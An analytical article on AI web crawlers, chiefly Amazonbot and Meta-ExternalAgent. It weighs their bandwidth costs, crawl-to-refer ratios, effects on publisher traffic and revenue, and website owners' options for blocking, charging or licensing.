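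The Haskell Foundation (2026), which supports the programming language Haskell, reported in its July 2026 log that it had found bot requests that "seemed designed to bust caching". A request can do this by, for example, adding meaningless text to a web address so that the server treats it as a new page. These requests were the largest source of outgoing traffic at the time, and the foundation reduced them with what it calls a very simple fix. The log doesn't identify the bots' operators. The trouble came from one bad pattern of requests rather than from crawling in general.

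*AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) reports a 300% surge in automated traffic that brought websites no new revenue. The article draws on a report by the web host Kinsta. According to ConfigDeck's summary, which cites the crawler Meta-ExternalAgent, the main finding is that poorly coded bots cause more operational trouble than sophisticated scrapers.

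The effect on libraries and archives is harder to assess. The Engelberg Center at New York University interviewed staff at galleries, libraries, archives and museums about bots that gather AI training data. Some were embarrassed by the tools they had for working out what was happening to their sites. Such an institution may know that its catalogue keeps going down, but not which company's crawler is responsible or what the outages cost.

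### How much would the bandwidth cost?

A rough calculation suggests that the bandwidth itself is cheap for Meta's crawlers. DataDome counted 9.1 billion requests by Meta's two main crawlers across more than 400 enterprises in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 7.6 million requests per enterprise per month if they are spread evenly over 400 enterprises.

Suppose the average response is 100 kilobytes. This is a guess, but a reasonable one for text, and SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) gives Cloudflare figures in which 73% of AI bots' requests are for HTML pages and only 4.5% are for images. Each enterprise would then send Meta about 760 gigabytes a month:

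7.6 million requests × 100 kilobytes = 760 gigabytes

AI Pay Per Crawl's *The Bandwidth Cost of AI Crawlers*, an anonymous guide and not a strong source, puts the price of a gigabyte at about $0.09 from a cloud provider and $0.04 from a content delivery network. At those prices, the bill would be between $30 and $68 a month. If the average response were a megabyte, as it might be on a site with many photographs, the bill would be ten times as high.

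The figure for DataDome's customers could be lower, since some block these crawlers and a blocked request uses hardly any data. Costs also vary widely around the average, as a few very large sites probably received most of the requests. Still, a few hundred dollars a month is negligible for an enterprise that can afford DataDome.

Rosewell told Brooker that the burden falls hardest on small, independent publishers. PatronView, a donor database, is a small site with a very large number of pages, and Amazon's search crawler was reading 117,000 of them a day. On the same assumptions, that is about 350 gigabytes a month, which would cost $32 at the cloud price. Many hosting plans include several terabytes, and on those plans the extra cost is zero.

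Rosewell's phrase "vast quantities of bandwidth" fairly describes Wikimedia's problem, but probably not a typical news site's. The larger costs are likely to be the computing needed to build pages that aren't in the cache, the spare capacity for bursts of traffic, and the time of the people who keep the site running. Wikimedia's engineers, for example, have to block crawlers constantly to keep its sites usable for readers. These costs will be very small for a site made of simple, unchanging pages.

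### How many visitors come back

Search engines also crawl heavily, and website owners have mostly accepted this because search engines send readers. Cloudflare's crawl-to-refer ratio is an attempt to measure the exchange. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) defines it in terms of requests for HTML pages:

crawl-to-refer ratio = pages requested by a company's crawlers ÷ pages people open by following a link from that company's services

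A ratio of 500 means the company's crawlers requested 500 pages for every page view the company sent back. The table combines quarterly figures from TechnologyChecker's *Search Engine Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) with SEOmator's October figures. Both sources took their figures from Cloudflare.

| Company | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.6 | 63 | No measurable referrals |
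| Perplexity | 230 | 153 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,257 | 870 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 91,702 | 5,143 | 484 |
| Microsoft | 43 | 33 | 39 |
| Google | 17 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio of crawling to referrals fell mainly because Claude began to send more people to websites. Claude's share of the referrals that Cloudflare tracks rose from 0.016% in May 2026 to 0.40% in October. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawler made far more requests and its referrals didn't keep up. The crawler's share of AI bot requests grew from 0.18% in June to 2.57% in October.

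OpenAI's October ratio of 782 is misleading, because most of the rise from 340 in September seems to come from referrals that Cloudflare could not recognise. Cloudflare recognises a referral by its referrer, a line in the request that names the site the visitor came from. ChatGPT also adds its own tag to the links it shows, so SEOmator could count visits to its own website both ways. In mid-September, about half of the tagged visits also had a referrer. By late October almost none did, although the number of tagged visits had grown. When Cloudflare introduced the ratio in July 2025, it noted that visits from Claude's app also carried no referrer, which would have made Anthropic's very high early ratios look somewhat worse than they were.

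The ratio also depends on the kind of site. In the first week of August 2025, Anthropic's was nearly 50,000 across Cloudflare's network but 2,500 on news sites, and OpenAI's was 887 overall but 152 on news sites. A news publisher that applies the network-wide figure to its own site is probably overstating the ratio.

Neither source lists a ratio for Amazon or Meta. For Meta, the nearest substitute is DataDome's report, which says those 9.1 billion requests brought "almost no real visitors" but doesn't give a number. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* changed this to "ZERO traffic" in its headline. The finding suits DataDome's business, but it is also to be expected, because Meta-ExternalAgent mainly collects training data, and training a model doesn't create a link for anyone to click.

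Meta says, however, that it uses Meta-WebIndexer to cite and link to pages in Meta AI's answers, so SEOmator overstates the case when it says Meta has no referral product at all. Meta may be where Anthropic was in early 2025, crawling at full scale for a product from which few people yet click through to websites. If so, its referrals could grow quickly. Alternatively, people may read Meta AI's answers inside WhatsApp and Instagram and rarely leave those apps.

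### A tiny share of readers, growing fast

Known Agents estimates that 0.1% of human page views on the websites it tracks come from AI chats. AI bots make roughly 10% of all page views on those sites and people make 66%, so the bots open about 150 pages for each page a person reaches from an AI chat. Because the 0.1% is rounded, the number of pages could be from 100 to 300.

Other estimates differ mostly because they are shares of different things. TollBit found that AI tools supply 0.12% of publishers' referrals, compared with roughly 80% from Google, according to Digiday. The marketing firm Conductor, also cited by Digiday, estimates that AI platforms supply about 1% of all traffic to sites in ten industries. The figure for SEOmator's own site was 2.9% in October, but people who read about search marketing presumably use chatbots heavily.

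AI chat is sending websites more visitors. Its share of human page views, which Known Agents put at 0.1%, was up 30% on the previous 90 days. At that pace, it would reach 1% in a little over two years. On DataDome's network, visits from ChatGPT rose 17% between the first and second quarters of 2026, even though its fetcher made fewer requests. Visits from Claude more than doubled, to 876,000.

Some sites already get many more AI referrals than average. Claude supplied 3.67% of the referrals Cloudflare tracked to computer and electronics sites in the third quarter of 2026, more than the search engine DuckDuckGo. ChatGPT was the largest AI referrer to news sites, with 0.09%. The crawling may be well worth it for a software company whose documentation Claude cites, but not for a newspaper.

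Websites can also benefit without getting clicks. According to Digiday, publishers are starting to treat AI assistants as a way of distributing their work, in which mentions and citations matter more than visits. This makes most sense for organisations whose income doesn't come from their web pages. A hotel can gain a guest through an assistant's recommendation even if the guest never visits its website. A newspaper that depends on advertising gets nothing from a mention unless it leads to a visit, a subscription or a licence fee.

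### Which bots cost websites their readers?

A crawl-to-refer ratio doesn't measure how many readers a site has lost. If a crawler copies 1,000 pages and sends one visitor, the ratio is 1,000 whether AI answers have kept 500 people away from the site or none. Testing the second half of Rosewell's claim requires evidence about people who would have visited if not for AI answers, and very little of it concerns the crawlers at the top of the 51Degrees ranking.

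Copying a page for training affects readership later, if at all. A model may learn enough from a thousand recipes to make a recipe site unnecessary, but nobody can trace that loss to a particular crawl. Training data also doesn't include this morning's news, so an assistant has to retrieve current pages through a fetcher or a search index to report it. Digiday calls retrieval the more immediate threat to publishers' traffic because an assistant can summarise an article that was never in its training data. Akamai likewise identifies fetchers, rather than training crawlers, as the particular concern for publishers.

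Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent may both collect training data, and neither is a fetcher. Either could still feed an index behind AI answers, which could reduce websites' readership. Their 7% of visits doesn't measure the size of any such loss.

The strongest evidence of lost readers is about Google. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* cites data from the analytics firm Chartbeat showing that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. Google had been expanding its AI overviews, and people are less likely to click on a link when they see such a summary, according to Pew Research Center data reported by Digiday.

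The 33% fall probably overstates the effect of AI because the comparison starts in November 2024, the month of the US presidential election. Cloudflare recorded a clear peak in Google's referrals to news sites on 5 and 6 November, and a comparison that starts from that peak will show a steep fall even if nothing else has changed. Cloudflare found smaller falls over a shorter period, with Google's referrals to news sites 9% lower in March 2025 than in January, and 15% lower in April.

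Google's overviews rely on pages that Googlebot collects for ordinary search. Googlebot is therefore the crawler with the clearest connection to lost readers, yet it has one of the lowest crawl-to-refer ratios, and 51Degrees excluded it. Rosewell is probably right that AI answers take readers from publishers, but his company's figures aren't evidence of that.

### Did publishers' revenue fall because of AI?

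British digital publishers' revenue fell by about 4.6% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, from £160.2 million to £152.9 million, according to the Association of Online Publishers' *Digital Publisher Revenues Saw 4.55% YoY Decline in Q1 2026* (2026). The trade body compiles the figures with the consulting firm Deloitte. Richard Reeves, the association's managing director, called the declines "the first tremors in an earthquake", but said AI wasn't the only cause.

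The fall coincided with the growth in AI bot visits, but that is weak evidence that the bots caused it. The Media Leader's *‘The first tremors in an earthquake’* reports that the index covers 13 publishers, eight of which grew. One large company's bad quarter could account for the whole decline. AI bots were also crawling heavily before the fall, yet the index had risen in each of the previous four quarters, including by 3.88% at the end of 2025, according to AOP's *Digital Publisher Revenues up by 3.88% YoY in Q4 2025* (2026).

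The details fit even less well with the idea that AI answers are keeping readers away. Display advertising income grew by 5.06%, although it depends on people opening pages and should be among the first to fall if they stop. Subscriptions were nearly flat. Almost £5 million of the £7.3 million net decline came from a miscellaneous category, which the AOP suggests fell because AI services replaced publishers' content and advertising agencies left a system for buying ads directly from publishers. Digital audio lost another £1.87 million, which the AOP finds hard to explain.

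Display income could have grown despite falling readership if advertisers paid more for each view. The index doesn't report page views or advertising prices, so it can't rule this out. A better test would compare the change in advertising income at publishers that lost a lot of search traffic with the change at similar publishers that lost little.

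## What can a website do about these crawlers?

A website can turn away Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent with three lines in its robots.txt, and both crawlers appear to comply nearly always, according to the best available figures. This works less well on fetchers and not at all on scrapers that pose as human visitors. Site owners can also block bots on the server, charge for access or negotiate a licence, although the known licences have gone mostly to large publishers.

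### Rules in robots.txt

This file refuses the two crawlers at the top of the 51Degrees ranking and admits the crawlers that Amazon and Meta use for AI search:

```
User-agent: Amazonbot
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /

User-agent: Amzn-SearchBot
User-agent: meta-webindexer
Allow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers covered by the rule below them. The slash in "Disallow: /" stands for the top of the site, so the rule covers every page. An owner who wanted to protect only an archive could write "Disallow: /archive/" instead. After the blank line, a second group names the search crawlers and lets them read everything.

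On a site with no other rules, the second group changes nothing, because a crawler may read whatever the file doesn't forbid. It matters if the file also contains a group for "User-agent: *", which covers every crawler the file doesn't name. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 27.2% of sites use such a group to refuse all bots. That is surprisingly high, since the rule also keeps out Googlebot unless the file makes an exception for it.

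Amazon and Meta warn that a change to robots.txt can take about 24 hours to work. Amazon's crawlers look for a separate file on each host, so rules at example.com don't cover shop.example.com. If the crawlers can't fetch the file and have no recent copy, they behave as if it didn't exist. A site could therefore lose this protection while its server is failing under heavy traffic.

Owners also can't use robots.txt to slow Amazonbot down, because Amazon doesn't support the "crawl-delay" line that some sites include to ask crawlers to pause between requests. Amazon does recognise a "noarchive" tag, which owners can add to individual pages to tell it not to train models on them. A crawler has to fetch a page to read its tag, so this saves no bandwidth, but it suits owners who mind the training more than the visits.

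The bots Amzn-User and Meta-ExternalFetcher may ignore robots.txt because a person has asked for the page, and FacebookExternalHit may ignore it when checking a link for malware. Known Agents points out that a new rule doesn't affect pages a crawler has already copied.

### Do crawlers follow the rules?

Known Agents estimates how much a crawler reduces its visits to a site that blocks it:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − observed page views ÷ expected page views)

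The expected number comes from sites that allow the crawler. Suppose the crawler makes 0.5% of page views on those sites. For a site with 20,000 page views a day, the expected number is then 100. If the site blocks the crawler but the crawler still opens three pages, the score is 100 × (1 − 3 ÷ 100) = 97%. If the crawler opens 150 pages, the score is zero, because the formula doesn't allow negative results.

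| Bots | Score |
|---|---|
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 99.7% |
| Amazonbot (30 October 2026) | 98.8% |
| All bots | 93.1% |
| Training crawlers and AI data suppliers | 90.9% |
| Googlebot | 89.9% |
| DeepSeekBot | 78.4% |
| OpenAI's OAI-AdsBot | 75.1% |

The lower scores in the table are weaker evidence of compliance than they look. Known Agents scores each blocked site on each day and then averages the results. If a crawler always ignored robots.txt but visited each site on only one day in ten, a blocked site would score 100% on the nine days without a visit and 0% on the tenth, for an average of 90%.

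This problem can't explain the results for Amazon and Meta. To reach 98.8% while ignoring the rules, Amazonbot would have to visit on only about 1.2% of days. Because it makes 0.57% of all page views on the tracked sites, it would need to make nearly half of a site's page views on those days. The same calculation for Meta-ExternalAgent gives an impossible share of more than 100%. Both crawlers must be staying away from most of the sites that refuse them.

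TollBit's findings are much less favourable. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* puts the figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 at 30% overall and 42% for OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User.

Fetchers account for much of the difference. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person has asked for the page. Perplexity says the same of its fetcher, while Anthropic promises that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* explains that TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Because TollBit counts requests, one very busy fetcher can dominate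 its total, whereas Known Agents gives every bot equal weight.

TollBit's percentage can rise even if no bot changes its behaviour. Suppose a fetcher ignores robots.txt and sends 10% of its requests to sites that disallow it, so its bypass rate is 10%. If more sites add rules against it, and all the sites that disallow it now receive 40% of its requests, the rate rises to 40%. Part of the increase since 2024 could therefore come from website owners writing more rules.

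The two companies disagree most about YouBot, a crawler run by the search company You.com. In the first half of 2026, TollBit found it on disallowed pages at nearly half of the European sites that had named it. Known Agents gives it a score of 100.0%. Both could be right, because a single request to a disallowed page puts a site in TollBit's count but barely affects the Known Agents score. YouBot's compliance may also have improved since the spring.

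Each company benefits from its own conclusion, since TollBit sells a paywall for bots and Known Agents sells a service that keeps robots.txt files up to date. But none of these TollBit figures is specific to Amazonbot or Meta-ExternalAgent, the two crawlers that led the 51Degrees ranking, so there is no real conflict about those two.

### Most sites refuse only a few crawlers

A crawler that follows a site's rules will keep visiting unless the site has a rule against it. Brooker reports that publishers refuse only about 21% of the AI scraper bots that Known Agents tracks. Adweek and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette refuse all of them, while CBS News, Semafor and Digital Spy refuse 2%. Of the 1,000 leading websites, 19.9% refuse Meta-ExternalAgent and 17.8% refuse Amazonbot.

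The 21% figure counts every bot equally, including many that rarely visit any site. In Known Agents' index, the five busiest training crawlers and data suppliers make 62% of the page views in their category, so naming those five would cover most of that traffic. On the sites that 51Degrees monitors, the three-line rule above could have removed up to 63% of AI bot sessions on 29 May. Some publishers also want AI assistants to find them, so a low percentage may be deliberate.

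Publishers that work with TollBit block far more often. In the second quarter of 2025, 52.5% of its American sites, 45.8% of its European sites and 13.5% of its Asia-Pacific sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. The Asia-Pacific sites received more than three times as many AI requests as the American ones, which TollBit suggests is partly because they set fewer rules for crawlers.

Differences in sites' rules against AI bots can't be the main reason for the regional differences in requests. If the rules stopped every AI bot and sites were otherwise alike, Asia-Pacific sites would receive 1.8 times as many requests as American sites (86.5 ÷ 47.5). European sites would also receive slightly more than American sites, but they actually received 27% fewer.

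### Blocking at the server or network

A server can refuse a crawler's requests without relying on the cooperation of the crawler's operator. The website's owner sets a rule on the server or through a company such as Cloudflare, and any request that matches the rule gets an error message instead of the page. Since December 2024, Cloudflare has also let publishers automatically block crawlers that disregard robots.txt.

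Cloudflare now sorts AI bots into three groups called Search, Agent and Training. Agent includes fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. Since 15 September 2026, the company has blocked Agent and Training bots by default on pages with advertising, but only for domains new to its network, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement signals that the owner wants a person to see the page.

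This kind of blocking can stop more crawlers than the owner intends. If a crawler does more than one job, Cloudflare applies the strictest rule that fits. Its policy says that customers who choose to block Training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, although existing customers could opt out before the change. An owner who only wanted to keep pages out of AI models might therefore lose visitors from Google. The same rule should also block Meta-ExternalAgent, which combines training with indexing, but few sites would miss it as much as Googlebot.

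Verifying a bot's identity matters more when a site wants to allow it than when it wants to block it. Blocking the name "Amazonbot" stops the real crawler and any scraper using that name. But if a site allows "Amzn-SearchBot" by name, anyone can get in by copying it, so the server should also check the visitor's IP address against Amazon's published list.

None of this reliably stops scrapers that look like people. TollBit describes services, including Firecrawl, Apify and Zyte, that crawl for AI developers and compete partly on how well they get past websites' defences. Some can solve the puzzles that sites use to check that a visitor is human. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's chief executive, told Digiday that most sites can use only one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools. Rosewell, who sells protection against bots, told Brooker that there is "no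 technical solution that can stop the bots entirely".

Strict blocking might push some AI companies towards these suppliers. A site owner would then see fewer visits from named crawlers and more that appear to come from people, and might wrongly conclude that the block had worked.

### Charging crawlers

A website can also ask a crawler's operator to pay for a page. The server sends back the web's standard code for "Payment Required" and a price instead of the page. The operator can then pay or go without the page.

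Charging crawlers even a low price per page would bring in more than the bandwidth costs. At a tenth of a cent per page, a price chosen only for illustration, Amazon would owe the donor database PatronView about $3,500 a month for the 117,000 pages its search crawler reads each day, compared with roughly $32 for the bandwidth. But Amazon could stop crawling the site, and PatronView would earn nothing.

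Demand from bots doesn't guarantee income either. Hits on TollBit's paywall rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but a hit means only that a website sent a bot to the paywall, not that anyone paid.

In July 2026, Cloudflare began to move from charging per crawl towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. Payment per answer is closer to what publishers say they are losing, but it does little for a site whose pages are used for training, since nobody can tell which of those pages contributed to a model's answer. Charging per crawl covers training too, and gives operators a reason to stop fetching pages that haven't changed.

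### Licences

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the standard from which 51Degrees borrowed some of its labels, lets a publisher link to its licence terms from robots.txt. The terms can treat training differently from AI search, so a publisher could allow one for free and charge for the other. Like robots.txt, RSL can't stop a crawler, but it may help show that an operator had fair notice of the publisher's terms. In their guides for site owners, Amazon and Meta promise to follow ordinary robots.txt rules but don't mention RSL.

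Large publishers can negotiate directly with AI companies, as the New York Times has with Amazon and News Corp has with Meta. The companies pay for the right to use the articles, and a publisher that has never blocked a crawler has less to offer them.

Digiday reasonably concludes that licensing deals with AI companies don't protect publishers from low referrals. TollBit found that the share of people who clicked through from AI tools to sites with these deals fell from 8.8% in early 2025 to 1.33% at the end of the year. That was still about five times the 0.27% average across TollBit's sites, but it is unclear whether the deals caused the difference, because AI companies tend to sign them with famous publishers, whose links people may be more willing to click anyway.

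Amazon Content Partners is a smaller offer for independent creators in the United States whose sites allow Amazonbot. It gives them $100 a month in hosting credits and an extra 1% commission on eligible sales. Amazon charges no fee, and creators can leave at any time. A blogger whose links produce $10,000 of eligible sales a month would gain about $200 a month, half of it in credits.

That is more than Amazonbot's visits are likely to cost a typical blog in bandwidth. The blogger gives up control over training, and leaving the programme later won't undo any that has already happened. The programme also gives bloggers who let in Amazon's crawler a tool for blocking, slowing or charging other companies' AI crawlers.

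### Rules for Google and a standard still in progress

A site that blocks Googlebot, however, disappears from Google's ordinary search results. To address this, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google on 3 June 2026 to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features. The rule covers AI overviews, AI Mode and the training of Google's models, including fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further examples.

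The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) forbids Google from lowering publishers' ranking or displaying their pages differently in ordinary search results because they use the controls. Google must also credit publishers clearly in AI answers and give them figures on how people engage with their content there, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes. Controls for individual pages will take the full period, PPC Land reports, and Google doesn't have to remove content from models it has already trained. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to extend the new search controls to other countries.

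Publishers have been slow to try Google's AI opt-out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, reports that some wanted to see the click figures first, which Google had to provide by 3 December. Their caution makes sense, because without those figures a publisher can't tell how many readers it would lose by leaving the AI features.

The British rule doesn't apply to Amazon or Meta, and it won't reduce crawling. Googlebot will still fetch a publisher's pages for ordinary search after the publisher opts out, and only the later use of those pages will change.

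The AI Preferences working group at the IETF is drafting a standard way for sites to state how others may use their content. In robots.txt, owners have to list crawlers by name and add a line for each new one. Under the new standard, an owner could write one rule against training that applied to every crawler. The standard is unfinished, and compliance would be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt.

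Cloudflare already adds its own signal to the robots.txt files it manages, indicating that bots may index a page, quote from it and link to it, but not reproduce it in full. Bots that abuse the signal lose their verified status on Cloudflare's network, which covers more than 20% of web domains, so bots have at least some reason to comply.

### Does blocking cost a site readers?

The best evidence on how blocking affects traffic comes from *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025). They studied 30 newspaper websites, most of which began to block AI bots in robots.txt in 2023. For each site that blocked the bots, they compared its change in traffic afterward with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked them. If traffic fell 10% at the sites that blocked and 3% at the others, the estimated effect of blocking would be a loss of 7 percentage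 points.

In the April 2026 version of the study, the estimate is about 7% over the first six weeks. The ranges in the table show how uncertain it is.

| Traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb (all visits) | −7.1% | −13.1% to −0.7% |
| Semrush (filtered to remove bots) | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (a panel of American households) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

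Comscore's data is the most relevant because it records only people, but the range of its estimate includes zero. PPC Land therefore goes too far when it says the decline is visible in human browsing data. An earlier version of the study, which PPC Land also covered, reported larger losses of 23% in SimilarWeb's data and 14% in Comscore's, but those figures are out of date.

The loss may also be temporary. When Zhao and Berman followed the papers for longer, the estimates stayed negative but became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the 50 largest lost about 7%, while sites ranked 101 to 500 showed no loss.

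The speed with which blocking would have reduced traffic is hard to explain. AI tools sent publishers few readers in 2023, and blocking a training crawler affects only models its operator trains later. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI tools mentioned the blocked papers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. That could happen within six weeks only if the tools were looking up pages live.

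Something else that changed at the same papers might explain the losses. The researchers found that traffic at the blocking papers had not been falling faster beforehand, that 19 of the 24 that blocked had made no other changes to robots.txt, and that randomly chosen blocking dates didn't produce similar losses. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they don't rule out that a publisher worried about AI also tightened its paywall in the same month. The comparison group was also small, since only six papers never blocked.

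The study is also a poor guide to blocking Amazon and Meta. Its main data ends in May 2024, two months before Meta-ExternalAgent appeared, and most newspapers blocked OpenAI's bots first. AI search has grown a lot since then, so a site that blocks an AI search crawler probably loses more readers now than it would have in 2023, though it may still lose almost none by blocking a training crawler.

Blocking Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent looks like a fairly safe choice for a site that objects to AI training, especially if it still allows both companies' search crawlers. The main uncertainty is that Meta-ExternalAgent also indexes pages, which might bring the site some readers. A site that earns money when assistants recommend it has less reason to block any of these crawlers.

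Publishers with several websites could test this themselves by blocking the crawlers on half of them, chosen at random, and comparing the number of human visitors over at least six months. With a shorter test, they could mistake a temporary dip for a lasting loss.
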